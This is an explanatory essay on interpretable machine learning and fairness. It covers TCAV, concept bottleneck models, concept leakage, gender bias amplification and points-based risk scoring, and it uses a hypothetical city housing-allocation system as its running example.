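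Next, the analyst takes a picture of a zebra and calculates how the network's score for "zebra" would change if the activations moved a tiny step along the arrow:

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

Here f(x) is the list of activations for the picture x, and h is the rest of the network, which turns activations into a zebra score. ∇h gives the rate at which that score changes with each activation, and v is the arrow, scaled to length one. If there are only two activations, the arrow is (0.6, 0.8) and the rates of change are (0.5, −0.2), the result is 0.30 − 0.16 = 0.14. This is positive, so making the picture more "striped" would raise the zebra score.

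The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures for which S(x) is positive. If that is true of 180 of 200 pictures, the score is 0.9. The score doesn't measure the size of the effect, so a concept with a tiny positive effect in every picture can score higher than one with a large positive effect in half of them.

Even a set of pictures with nothing in common will produce an arrow. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the calculation with different random pictures, typically 500 times, and discard any concept whose scores don't differ significantly from 0.5.

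TCAV can expose bias. In two widely used image networks, Kim and colleagues found that the concept "female" was highly relevant to the label "apron", and they confirmed an earlier finding that the label "ping-pong ball" depended on a particular race. Neither network had gender or race among its labels. The researchers also tested TCAV on a problem where they knew roughly what the right answer was. They trained networks on pictures with captions, some of them wrong, then tested each network without captions to see how much it had relied on them. TCAV scores closely matched the networks' real reliance on picture or caption. When 50 people used heat maps of important pixels to judge whether the picture or the caption mattered more, they were right only 52 percent of the time, about as often as by guessing.

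Whatever the example pictures have in common becomes part of the concept. Kim and colleagues made an arrow for "CEO" and used it to rank pictures of stripes. The top three were pinstripes, presumably because the CEOs in the example pictures wore suits. The same could happen with text. If caseworkers illustrate "socially isolated" with fifty sets of interview notes, all about people who live alone, the arrow will point partly toward living alone. Isolated people in large households may then end up on the wrong side of the boundary. The significance test wouldn't catch this, because an arrow for living alone would also give consistent results. Popoola and Sheppard describe a medical version, in which example images from majority patients represent a concept poorly for minority patients, again without testing it.

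### Building the decision out of concepts

A concept bottleneck model removes the need to search for concepts afterward. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived an older idea and wrote it as

ŷ = f(g(x))

The first part, g, takes the input x and returns one value for each concept. The second part, f, takes only those values and produces the decision ŷ. The housing applicant's values were 0.9 for "cannot manage daily tasks" and 0.1 for "socially isolated". Suppose f multiplies these by 4 and 3, as the points sheet does, and the city offers a place when the total reaches 6. The applicant gets 3.6 + 0.3 = 3.9.

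To train such a model, the builder needs past cases labeled with both the concepts and the right decision. Koh and colleagues compared three ways to train it:

- Independent training teaches g to predict the concepts and, separately, teaches f to decide from the true concept labels.
- Sequential training teaches g first and then teaches f to decide from g's predictions, errors included.
- Joint training teaches both at once, by minimizing the error in the decision plus λ times the error in the concepts.

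The smaller λ is, the further the concept values can move from the human labels to improve the decision.

The researchers tested all three on 36,369 knee x-rays and 11,788 bird photographs. The model graded arthritis in the x-rays using ten concepts, such as bone spurs, and chose among 200 bird species using 112 concepts, such as wing color. The x-ray results show the typical error on a scale from 0 to 3, and the bird results show the share of wrong answers.

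| Model | X-ray error | Bird error |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

Using the concepts did not reduce accuracy on x-rays, but it reduced accuracy on birds by between 2 and 7 percentage points. The x-ray task is unusually favorable because radiologists use those same concepts to assign the grade, whereas there is no agreed list of concepts that defines who needs supported housing.

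Building the concepts into a model also makes them easier to read from it. When Koh and colleagues tried to recover the bird concepts from an ordinary network with simple classifiers like those in TCAV, 9 percent of the answers were wrong. The bottleneck models got only about 3 percent wrong.

For a refused applicant, the most important feature of these models is that people can correct the concept values. If a doctor's letter shows that the applicant really is isolated, a caseworker can change the 0.1 for isolation to 1, which raises the total from 3.9 to 6.6. On the x-rays, correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the typical error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3. Those corrections came from labels already in the dataset, not from radiologists working with the model, so the result shows how much correct information can help, but not how often people supply it.

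Correcting concept values doesn't always help. When the researchers trained a joint model on the x-rays with λ at only 0.01, replacing its concept values with the true ones made the grades slightly worse. The second part of the model had learned to use values that no longer meant quite the same thing as the labels. The independent model benefited most when all ten concepts were corrected, because its second part had learned from true labels. A city that expects appeals therefore has a reason to prefer independent training, even though the independent model was slightly less accurate without corrections.

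### Who chooses the concepts

Experts have traditionally supplied the concepts. They know which facts matter, but their list of concepts will reflect their profession's habits. A caseworkers' list might include "lives alone" but leave out "has nobody to confide in", and so serve isolated people in crowded homes badly. Such concepts can be culturally specific, in that their meaning or outward signs depend on knowledge or practices that only some groups share.

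The people who label the cases also shape the concepts. The labels on the bird photographs were noisy, so Koh and colleagues cleaned them by majority vote. If more than half of the crows in the data had black wings, they labeled every crow as having black wings. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) found that this harms unusual birds. When most birds of a species had black underparts, the model could need to predict black underparts even for a bird without them in order to name the species correctly. Correcting the color to match the photograph could make the model name the wrong species. In the paper's hypothetical human parallel, most physicians in the data are white, and the model can recognize an Asian physician as a physician only by first predicting that he is white.

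A housing model could go wrong in the same way if its builder labeled every successful applicant "lives alone" because most of them did. An applicant from a large household would then qualify only if the model mistakenly marked them as living alone, and could lose the place by correcting the mistake. Labeling each applicant separately, as was done for each patient in the x-ray data, avoids the problem.

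Labeling is expensive, so many builders now ask a language model to write the concepts. Tong, Salaun and colleagues (2026) did this in *Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification* for a model that recognizes actions in photographs. They asked GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, for the most important features of each action, the things most often seen around it, and a broader category for it. Three filters removed phrases that were too long or too similar to an action or to another concept, which left 1,976 concepts. For one picture of frying, the most influential concepts were "a stove", "a kitchen" and "an oven". These suit many homes, but plenty of people fry food over a fire or at a street stall.

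A concept list written in English also starts out missing some concepts from other cultures. *Challenges and Strategies in Cross-Cultural NLP* (2022) reports that about a quarter of the concepts in one sample from non-Western cultures had no match in WordNet, a large database of English words. A model's builder can still describe such a concept in a phrase, but only if someone thinks of it.

The evidence on whether language models default to Western meanings is mixed. In *Metaphors We Compute By*, Chang, Qu and Li (2026) asked Google's Gemini 3 Flash to complete sentences such as "Family is like ..." for five ideas: time, death, success, family and freedom. For each idea, they collected 20 answers without naming a culture and 20 for each of the United States, Japan, China, India and Brazil. They converted all 600 answers into numbers representing their meaning and checked whether the answers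 for no particular culture were closer to the American ones than to those for each other country.

Six of the 20 comparisons showed a significant American lean: time compared with India and Brazil, death compared with China, India and Brazil, and freedom compared with India. In two others, the model's default was closer to Japan (for success) and Brazil (for freedom) than to the United States. The remaining twelve, including all four for family, showed no significant difference. Family is the idea closest to social isolation, so this study doesn't directly support the worry about the housing list, although 20 answers per country could easily miss a modest difference.

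Naming a culture in the request was a poor remedy. When Chang and colleagues asked a model for Indian metaphors for death and told it to avoid clichés, 17 of the 20 answers described a clay pot breaking and the air inside it rejoining the sky. A builder who asks for signs of isolation in a particular community may likewise get one familiar image repeatedly.

In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) gave twelve language models ten questions about values from international surveys. They placed the answers on a map that arranges countries along two axes, from survival to self-expression and from traditional to secular values. Two models refused too many questions to be placed. The other ten, including four developed in China, all fell on the self-expression side, which Nguyen and Ahmad interpret as a Western lean. Their positions on the traditional-to-secular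 axis varied widely, from −1.7 to 4.0.

The positions were also unreliable. For 49 of 117 pairs of model and question, rewording the prompt and repeating the question produced more variation than there was between models. Changing only the tone of the instructions moved one model by 2.4 units, about the distance between some countries. The general lean looks fairly well supported, but a claim that a particular model shares a particular country's values does not. Nine of the twelve models have 8 billion parameters or fewer, so the results may not apply to the largest current models.

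Neither study had a model write concepts for a decision about people, so the evidence that model-written concept lists lean Western is indirect. It is also stronger for some ideas than for others.

### Whether the model recognizes a concept in everyone

A well-chosen concept doesn't help an applicant if the model fails to detect it in that applicant's file. Models that work with images often detect concepts using CLIP, a network trained on 400 million pairs of pictures and text that scores how well a phrase matches a picture. *Bridging the Digital Divide* (2023) tested CLIP on Dollar Street, a collection of household photographs from different countries and income levels. CLIP was more likely to represent pictures from poorer homes inaccurately. The study also found that the same kind of thing varied more in appearance among poorer homes, which makes it harder to recognize. For example, stoves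 in wealthy homes usually look alike, while a stove in a poor home might be a gas ring, a clay oven or three stones around a fire.

Newer image models may do better, but concept models still rely on CLIP. For example, Tong and colleagues used it in 2026 to score all their concepts.

*If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) compares labels from several image-text models with labels from people. On photographs of celebrities' faces, with concepts such as hair color and glasses, CLIP averaged 58 percent precision (how often a concept it marked as present was there) and 65 percent recall (the share of true cases it found). Quality depended heavily on the task. Another model, Grounding DINO, reached 97 percent precision and 90 percent recall on images of birds, but only 56 and 54 percent on the faces.

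Models with poor concepts still made good decisions. One model that learned its concepts from CLIP scored 0.99, where 1 is perfect, at predicting whether a celebrity was a man or a woman, while a model trained on human labels scored 0.95. But at recognizing the concepts themselves, the CLIP-trained model scored only 0.41, compared with 0.75 for the model trained on human labels. So a vendor that reports only how often its decisions are right tells the city almost nothing about whether the concepts in its letters are right. Debole and colleagues did not compare concept accuracy between groups of people.

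Searches of the preprint literature found no study that tested a concept bottleneck model across cultures or reported its concept accuracy separately for different groups of people. The evidence that recognition is less accurate for some groups comes from image-text models tested on their own. It is reasonable to expect the errors to carry over when those models supply the concepts, but the size of the effect is unknown.

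A useful test would need better labels than the ones used in training. If caseworkers have misread large households, the model will learn their mistake, and it will look equally accurate for everyone when the city checks it against their records. To find the error, the city would have to re-interview a sample of applicants, using interviewers who know what isolation looks like in each community, and compare the model's predictions with the new answers.

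### How a concept's value can carry something else

Even when a concept is well chosen and the model recognizes it, concept leakage can put extra information into the concept's value. *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models* (Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a small dataset. The data form four clusters of points at different heights, and the concept is "above zero". The right answer alternates between A and B from one cluster to the next, so knowing whether a point is above zero doesn't help choose between A and B.

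The last column of this simplified version shows the concept value a model would give the center of each cluster if it converted height h to a number between 0 and 1 using the common formula 1 / (1 + e^(−h)).

| Height | Above zero? | Right answer | Concept value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | yes | A | 0.88 |
| 1 | yes | B | 0.73 |
| −1 | no | A | 0.27 |
| −2 | no | B | 0.12 |

The second part of the model can learn that 0.88 means A and 0.73 means B, even though a person would read both values as "probably above zero". In the experiment, a model that used the decimals was right 85.6 percent of the time. When the researchers rounded each value to yes or no, accuracy fell to 49.5 percent, no better than a coin toss.

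Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, express the amount of leakage as

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

where y is the right answer, c the true concept, ĉ the model's value for it, and H the uncertainty that remains about y. At the four cluster centers, the true concept leaves one bit of uncertainty, the same as a coin toss, and adding the decimal leaves none. The leakage is one bit. In real data, the researchers estimate the two uncertainties by training one classifier on the true concepts and another on the true concepts plus the model's values. They tested the measure mostly on artificial data, where it generally moved in the right direction but sometimes came out negative, which is impossible for the real quantity.

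An auditor checking for fairness could replace y with ethnicity to measure how much the concept values reveal about ethnicity beyond what the true concepts do. In the housing system, isolated people might get 0.88 for "socially isolated" if they live alone and 0.73 if they live with relatives. If the second part of the model treats 0.73 as a reason for low priority, the decision will depend on household type, and through it on ethnicity, although neither is a listed concept. Neither group of applicants could tell this from a letter that says "socially isolated: yes".

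Lockhart and colleagues say that rounding prevents leakage completely. Makonnen and colleagues disagree, citing 2021 research by Mahinpei and colleagues in which rounded concepts still leaked, though less. Rounding also discards real uncertainty about the concepts. To preserve it, Lockhart and colleagues propose running the concept predictor many times with random parts switched off, rounding each result, and averaging the rounded results. In a dataset where uncertainty about the concept was a clue to the answer, this raised accuracy from 51.9 percent with plain rounding to 95.2 percent. In the four-cluster example, accuracy stayed at 49.7 percent, so the leak did not return.

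### Gender leakage in photographs of 200 actions

Popoola and Sheppard say that protected attributes can leak through concepts, and Tong and colleagues measured this for gender. They took 20,792 pictures of men and women performing 200 actions, such as frying and pedaling, from ImSitu, a collection of photographs labeled by action. Men and women were almost equally common overall, but not within each action. Always guessing the more common gender for the action would be right 61.5 percent of the time.

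The researchers compared a concept model with an ordinary network that used the same CLIP image encoder. They measured unfairness as bias amplification, which is how accurately someone could guess a person's gender from the model's predicted action, minus how accurately they could guess it from the true action label. Before making this comparison, the researchers added enough random errors to the true labels to make them as inaccurate as the model's predictions. If the two accuracies were 70 and 62 percent, bias amplification would be 8 percentage points. A positive value means that actions and gender are more strongly linked in the model's predictions than in the data.

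The ordinary network identified 44.10 percent of actions correctly and had a bias amplification of 8.68 percent. The concept model identified 41.51 percent correctly and had a bias amplification of 8.19 percent. Using concepts removed only about a twentieth of the bias amplification, even though most of the concepts had nothing to do with gender.

One photograph, which the model correctly labeled as frying, suggests why. The concepts with the most weight made sense, but 332 concepts contributed to the decision. When the researchers kept only the 25 largest contributions, the label changed to cooking. The other 307 were individually tiny and often hard to connect with frying, but together they weighed about as much as the top eight. A list of the top 25 would have given readers a sensible explanation that did not account for the result. Popoola and Sheppard credit concept models with stronger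 guarantees of faithfulness because the concepts are part of the model. That is true of the full list of 332, which is too long to print in a letter to an applicant.

Tong and colleagues then tried to remove the concepts that revealed gender. To find them, they trained the model to predict gender and looked at which concepts it used most. For men these included "a necktie", "a football" and "a surgeon", and for women "a blouse", "a nurse" and "a midwife". But the model also associated "clay" and "a mat" with men, and "a goal" and "a mixer" with women. The researchers also had a language model rate the concepts for bias, and removed the 46 it rated most biased.

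When they removed biased concepts and retrained the model, it became no fairer. They attribute this to the new model picking up gender from the values of the remaining concepts, nearly all of which contained a little information about it. Setting the unwanted concepts to zero in the already trained model worked slightly better. Doing this for the 50 concepts that best predicted gender lowered bias amplification by 0.5 points, and doing it for the 46 that the language model had picked lowered it by 0.3. Accuracy fell by about 0.6 points. A city that deleted "lives with relatives" from its list of concepts could have the same problem if other concepts also contained information about household type.

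Two other techniques did more. The first is a filter that keeps only the highest-scoring concepts for each picture and sets the rest to zero. The second is adversarial training, in which a second model is trained to predict gender from the first model's output, while the first is trained to predict the action correctly and make gender harder to predict. Each cell gives accuracy and then bias amplification, in percent.

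| Model | Before adversarial training | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 44.10 / 8.68 | 42.83 / 7.21 |
| Concept model | 41.51 / 8.19 | 40.06 / 6.87 |
| Concept model with filter | 43.35 / 7.84 | 42.69 / 6.29 |

Tong and colleagues report a 28 percent cut in bias, from 8.68 for the ordinary network to 6.29 for the filtered concept model with adversarial training. Adversarial training alone cut bias by 16 to 20 percent, depending on the model, and it worked on the ordinary network too. The fairest way to judge the concepts is therefore to compare models that both had adversarial training. In that comparison, the filtered concept model had 0.92 points less bias than the ordinary network at almost the same accuracy, which is a real advantage but much smaller than 28 percent.

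Adversarial training also requires a record of each person's gender during training, whereas the filter does not. For a housing system, the city would need records of applicants' ethnicity, and would have to do the same for every other characteristic it wanted to protect. The experiment tested only gender, and the models labeled actions rather than deciding anything about the people in the pictures. It is good evidence that removing suspicious words from a concept list is not enough, but it doesn't show how much information about culture leaks through concepts.

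### The case for allowing some leakage

Most researchers treat leakage as a defect, but Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that some of it is necessary, because real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. If a list of animal features lacks "scales", a model that uses only the list will struggle to identify reptiles. The photograph contains the missing information, but it can reach the decision only by leaking through alongside the listed concepts.

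Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign when the extra information makes up for what the concepts lack and each concept keeps a separate part of its own, so that a person can correct one concept without disturbing the rest. To encourage this, the builder adds a penalty during training for every wrong decision the model makes when all its concepts are set to their true values.

The main experiment used the bird photographs with only 22 concepts. A strict model, trained independently to limit leakage, classified 47.61 percent of the birds correctly. A leaky model with the same 22 concepts, 500 additional unnamed values and the new penalty classified 73.31 percent correctly. It predicted the concepts almost as well as the strict model, and it improved when the researchers corrected them. The two models also gave the most weight to mostly the same concepts. For a typical species, they shared 4.31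 of the five values with the largest weights, nearly as many as the 4.45 shared by two strict models trained from different random starting points. Without the penalty, the leaky model shared only 2.01 with the strict model.

These results refute the claim that leakage always makes correction useless. They are less convincing about explanation, because the leaky model's gain of almost 26 points of accuracy over the strict one has to come from information outside the 22 concepts. Comparing the five largest weights can't detect that information, for the same reason that the top 25 concepts could not account for the photograph of frying. An applicant could see the right concepts in the refusal letter, confirm that all of them were correct, and still have lost the place because of the unnamed values.

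Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a strict model would explain no more than this and would make worse decisions. That is a fair answer if the list of concepts is fixed, but a city can add to its list. If the unnamed values greatly improve decisions, the list is missing something important, which the city can look for and name. Espinosa Zarlenga also accepts that leakage may let a model exploit misleading patterns in the data, with consequences for fairness, and does not rebut this concern.

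Removing leakage could harm a minority too. Suppose the list includes "lives with relatives" but nothing about whether those relatives help the applicant. A strict model has to treat a supported applicant and a neglected one alike if their other concepts match. A leaky model might detect the neglect from the interview notes and give the neglected applicant a higher priority, though the reason would not appear in its letter. Members of a community that the list's writers knew little about would be the most likely to depend on information missing from the list. The city could train both versions and compare their errors in each group before choosing one, provided the past decisions it checks them against were right.

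## Scoring models: what a fully visible calculation guarantees

In a scoring model, everything that can change an applicant's total appears on the score sheet. *FasterRisk* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) traces such models back at least to 1928, when Ernest Burgess gave prisoners between 0 and 21 points to estimate their chances on parole. Doctors now use hundreds of these scores. CHADS₂, which estimates the risk of stroke, gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and being 75 or older, and two for an earlier stroke.

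A panel of experts chose the items and points in CHADS₂. Other developers fit a statistical model and round its weights to whole numbers. Newer methods let a computer choose the items and points together.

### How a computer chooses the points

Suppose the city has records of past applicants. For each applicant, the records list thirty yes-or-no facts and whether the person had a crisis, such as a hospital admission or an eviction, in the following year. The city wants a sheet with five items, each worth a whole number of points between −5 and 5. There are about 14 billion possible sheets within those limits.

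Ustun and Rudin (2016), in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, describe a method called RiskSLIM that looks for the sheet with the lowest value of

(1/n) Σ log(1 + exp(−yᵢsᵢ)) + C₀ × (number of items)

Here n is the number of past applicants, sᵢ is person i's total plus a constant, and yᵢ is +1 if that person had a crisis and −1 if not. The first part is an average penalty, which is small when people who had a crisis have high totals and the others have low ones. C₀ is the amount added for each item used. If C₀ is 0.01, the method adds an item only if it lowers the average penalty by at least 0.01. The builder can also set a firm limit on the number of items.

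A second formula turns the total into a probability:

P(crisis) = 1 / (1 + exp(−s))

RiskSLIM produced a five-item scoring sheet for predicting whether a released prisoner would be arrested within three years. Its constant works out to −1, so a total of 0 gives a predicted risk of 26.9 percent, 1 gives 50 percent and 2 gives 73.1 percent.

Checking every sheet would take too long, so RiskSLIM approximates the curved penalty with straight lines that never rise above it. This lets it rule out large families of sheets at once. If it finishes, it also proves that no other sheet within the same limits scores better on the same data. The city could find out how much a ban on using "lives with relatives" worsens the result on that data by comparing the best sheet that may use it with the best one that may not. Ustun and Rudin include fairness among the requirements a builder can add, for example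 as a limit on how far the rates of favorable predictions may differ between two groups. But the builder has to add it, because the basic formula does not reward fairness.

Rounding an ordinary model is faster but can badly distort it. In an example from Liu and colleagues, the weights 1.45, 0.87, 0.83, 0.47, 0.23 and 0.15 round to 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the strongest item counts no more than the next two, and the last three drop out of the model. Their method, FasterRisk, first finds a good short model with decimal weights. It then swaps items one at a time to collect other short models that fit nearly as well. Finally, it multiplies each model's weights by up to twenty different numbers, rounds the results carefully, and keeps the best version.

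In the housing case, the decimal weights might be 2.1, 1.4, 0.9, 1.1 and −1.0, with a constant of −3. Doubling them before rounding gives this sheet:

| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| Cannot manage daily tasks | 4 |
| Socially isolated | 3 |
| Hospital stay in the past year | 2 |
| Eviction in the past two years | 2 |
| Lives with relatives | −2 |

Because the weights were doubled, the formula divides (total − 6) by 2: P(crisis) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(total − 6)/2)). The city prints the resulting probabilities so that nobody has to calculate them.

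| Total | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a crisis | 5% | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 92% |

The applicant who cannot manage daily tasks and lives with relatives now has two points. On the earlier four-item sheet, a tick for "socially isolated" would have been enough to get a flat. On the new sheet, it would raise the total only to five, and the cutoff is still six.

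FasterRisk takes minutes. When Liu and colleagues gave RiskSLIM fifteen minutes, it could not finish a sheet with more than two items on one set of criminal records, or more than one item on a set of credit records. FasterRisk also ranked people more accurately. It produces a collection of sheets that are nearly equal in accuracy, which may matter more for fairness. On records of breast biopsies, it produced two five-item sheets that shared four items, each worth the same points on both. One ranked a random malignant case above a random benign one 85.3 percent of the time, and the other 85.9 percent. If the city finds two housing sheets that close, and only one mentions relatives, it can use the other and lose little or no accuracy.

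Researchers are still changing what the computer optimizes. In *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit*, Chi and Birbil (2026) choose points by how useful the resulting decisions are instead of how well the probabilities fit. *Gradient Boosted Risk Scores* (2026) builds the sheet directly from decision rules, because converting a regression model's weights into points loses information.

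### Rudin's argument for readable models

The best-known argument for using such models is in Rudin (2018), *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. A black box here is a model that is secret or too complicated to follow. Rudin argues that people making high-stakes decisions should use a readable model from the start instead of explaining a black box afterward.

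Rudin says that simple models often predict about as well as complex ones when the data consist of meaningful facts, such as age or number of arrests. COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate the risk of re-arrest, needs more than 130 factors. A rule list with three rules about age, sex and prior offenses was about as accurate on data from Broward County, Florida. In a rule list, the first rule that fits a person determines the prediction. The organizers of a 2018 credit contest told entrants to build a black box and then explain it, but an additive model won a prize. Such a model works like a points sheet but can use a curve for each input instead of fixed points. Rudin reports no difference in performance between the contest's readable models and its black boxes.

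Rudin next argues that post hoc explanations "must be wrong", because an explanation that matched the black box completely could replace it. If explanations match the black box 90 percent of the time, nobody knows which 10 percent to distrust. An explanation can also match every prediction but give the wrong reasons. For example, because age and criminal history are correlated with race, the explanation for a prediction might be "predicted to be arrested because they are black" even though the model never uses race.

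Explanations can also leave out too much to be useful. Rudin shows two heat maps of the same photograph, one explaining why a network might classify it as a husky and the other why it might classify it as a flute. The maps look almost identical because they show which parts of the image the network used, but not how it used them.

The other two premises are practical. A judge often has information that the model doesn't use. COMPAS doesn't include the seriousness of the current crime, so the judge has to account for it separately, but may not realize it is missing. On a points sheet, anyone can see the omission. Longer questionnaires are also more likely to contain mistakes. If 1 percent of answers contain a typing error, 73 percent of forms with 130 answers will have at least one error, compared with 5 percent of forms with five answers.

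Rudin concludes that black boxes should be banned for some high-stakes decisions if a readable model performs equally well. A milder proposal would allow black boxes but require organizations that introduce them to report how accurate readable models were on the same task.

An explanation can be partial and still true, so the claim that explanations must be wrong is too strong. For example, "The model gives low priority to everyone who lives with relatives and has had no hospital stay" could be true without exception while describing only a small part of what the model does. Rudin's reasoning shows that no explanation simpler than the model can reproduce all of it. But a true, partial explanation may leave out the fact that someone contesting a decision needs to correct.

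Philosophers have replied that an explanation can be useful without copying the model. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) points out that we rely on human experts whose explanations don't describe how they reached their judgments. It cites an experiment in which radiologists working with a model were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions when they also had heat maps. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) argues that researchers should refine and test post hoc explanations instead of abandoning them, much as scientists manage human biases without giving up on expert judgment.

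These are good reasons to give a radiologist a heat map, but weaker reasons to give one to a refused applicant. The radiologist can look at the x-ray and overrule the model, and benefits from an explanation that helps on average. The applicant has only one case, cannot overrule anyone, and needs to know which entry in the file caused the refusal. If testing is the solution, it has to be done separately for each group.

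### How much accuracy does a readable model cost?

Rudin's first premise has drawn the most dispute. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) narrows it to noisy problems, where people with the same recorded facts can have different outcomes. For example, two prisoners with identical files may behave differently after release. Complex networks dominate tasks where the same input always has the same answer, such as recognizing a chair in a photograph. These tasks include most work with images and language.

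The reasoning behind this uses the Rashomon effect, which means that many different models can fit the same data about equally well. When outcomes are noisy, complicated models tend to fit chance patterns in the data and do badly on new cases. According to *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023), analysts respond by moving to simpler kinds of models, and a larger share of these are about as good as the best. The more good models there are, the more likely one is short enough to read. This makes a good readable model likely on noisy problems, but doesn't prove that one exists for any particular dataset.

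Recent tests are mixed. In *XNNTab* (2025), logistic regression, the ordinary statistical model behind many points sheets, came close to a leading black box on one dataset, scoring 0.701 against 0.716, where 1 is perfect. On another, it scored 0.358 against 0.974. A readable decision tree scored 0.932 on that second dataset, so most of the loss came from using a model that can only add up straight-line effects. Rudin makes the same distinction: in a linear model, predicted risk has to rise or fall steadily with age, while a sheet with separate points for different age ranges doesn't have this limit. But on a third dataset the tree scored only 0.448 against the black box's 0.638, so switching to another familiar readable model doesn't always bring the score close to the black box's.

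*Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes one study of 16 drug-research tasks in which black boxes were slightly more accurate, and another on public policy that found no direct trade-off. The largest recent comparison, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026), tested 16 readable methods on 216 datasets but no black boxes, so it doesn't settle whether black boxes are more accurate. It found that, for yes-or-no predictions, no readable method was reliably best, and that methods designed to find very short models took much longer to train.

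Some researchers have made complex models easier to inspect instead. In *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026), a large model that predicts by weighting past cases averaged 82.87 percent accuracy on 55 datasets, compared with 83.05 percent for the standard version. The weights show which past cases counted, which is useful to an analyst, but an applicant can't check the calculation by hand.

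Rudin still holds that well-optimized points sheets can match black boxes in many applications, which is weaker than claiming they usually do. Housing need is a noisy problem, so the city has a good chance of finding a short sheet that loses little accuracy. It should still train a black box for comparison. If the black box is much better, the sheet is probably missing something, which will hurt the people whose needs depend on it.

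### What is guaranteed, and for whom

If the city calculates every total from the sheet and sends each applicant the completed sheet, the explanation is the calculation itself. The two match for every applicant, so the average difference between them is zero in every group, and there is no gap between groups. No method that approximates a model can guarantee this in advance.

The guarantee also helps auditors. Balagopalan and colleagues showed that a stand-in model can distort the apparent gap between groups' rates of favorable decisions. Completed sheets record the actual calculation, so if they show that one group gets fewer flats, that gap exists in the decisions themselves.

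The city can easily lose the guarantee. If a manager overrules some totals, the sheet no longer explains those decisions. If the city asks a language model to turn the points into a friendlier letter, the letter is a new explanation and can be wrong, like the letters in which gpt-4o-mini presented an employee's advantage as a drawback.

Popoola and Sheppard credit Rudin with showing that readable models guarantee the quality of explanations "uniformly across all individuals". Rudin herself claims that such models explain themselves faithfully. This implies that the explanations are faithful for every individual, but it doesn't guarantee four other things people might mean by quality.

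The items may not be valid for every group. If a caseworker fails to recognize isolation in a crowded home, the ticks will be wrong even if they are added up correctly. The computer may also have learned to predict the wrong outcome. Popoola and Sheppard describe a commercial healthcare algorithm that used the cost of care to measure need. Care for Black patients had cost less than care for other patients with the same needs, because Black patients had less access to it, so the algorithm gave them too little help. The housing sheet could contain a similar error. Relatives who provide exhausting care may prevent a hospital admission, so the records show no crisis and the computer learns to deduct two points.

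The items in a scoring model may be proxies for group membership. Burgess's parole model openly counted being a "recent immigrant" as a sign of risk. A modern scoring sheet can do something similar less openly. One example from Liu and colleagues predicts who earns more than $50,000 and gives four points for being married. With no other items ticked, those points raise the predicted chance of earning that much from 13.6 to 65 percent. If a landlord used the sheet to choose tenants, any group with a lower marriage rate would tend to score lower, and the fact that every applicant could see why wouldn't make the item acceptable.

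Points may be harder for some people to gain than for others. Someone whose hospital automatically sends records to the city can easily claim two points for a documented hospital stay, while someone who was treated abroad and has to pay for a translation will find it harder. Both get the same number of points, and the sheet doesn't record the difference in effort.

Finally, nobody has to show applicants the scoring sheet. According to Rudin, the documentation for COMPAS suggests that the model would be readable if its owner published it. It remains a black box because it is a trade secret. Even if a model fits on an index card, its owner can keep it secret, and an owner that sells predictions one at a time has a financial reason to do so.

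### Testing the table of architectures

Popoola and Sheppard rate scorecards and concept bottleneck models in a single row of their table, with a "yes" for every axiom except epistemic accessibility. The five-item housing sheet shows how much those ratings cover.

Suppose all applicants have the same needs. None can manage daily tasks, and all have had a hospital stay in the past year, which together are worth six points. Among applicants from an ethnic minority, 80 percent live with relatives, compared with 20 percent of the majority. Living with relatives has nothing to do with need here, so it is only a proxy. Applicants who live alone keep their six points and get a flat. Those who live with relatives drop to four points and are refused.

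| Axiom | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Process consistency | Depends | Applicants with the same needs get different sheets, but they count as similar only if the comparison ignores living arrangements |
| Counterfactual stability | Holds | No item mentions ethnicity, so changing only that entry changes nothing |
| Distributional parity | Fails | The sheet deducts two points from 80 percent of one group and 20 percent of the other |
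| Actionability symmetry | Fails | Averaged over everyone, the minority is 1.6 points short of the cutoff and the majority 0.4 |

The pass on counterfactual stability is the most misleading result. Popoola and Sheppard call this axiom the formal statement of explanation invariance, their definition of a fair explanation. Yet the sheet passes the axiom and fails the definition, because people with the same needs have an 80 percent chance of seeing the deduction in one group and a 20 percent chance in the other. The axiom and the definition would give the same result only if changing someone's ethnicity also changed whatever follows from it, such as the likelihood of living with relatives. To make that change, an auditor needs a theory of how ethnicity affects living arrangements, which the sheet doesn't provide.

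Whether the actionability axiom holds depends on whom the auditor counts. If the auditor averages over refused applicants only, both groups are exactly two points short, and the axiom holds. But the formula that Popoola and Sheppard give averages over the whole group, and then the axiom fails. In either case, the only way to recover the two points is to move out of the family home.

This is all consistent with Popoola and Sheppard's position. They define "yes" to mean that a kind of model "admits satisfaction by design", so a builder can make a sheet that satisfies the axiom, though not every sheet has to. If the city deletes "lives with relatives", every applicant in the example has six points and the same explanation, and all four axioms hold.

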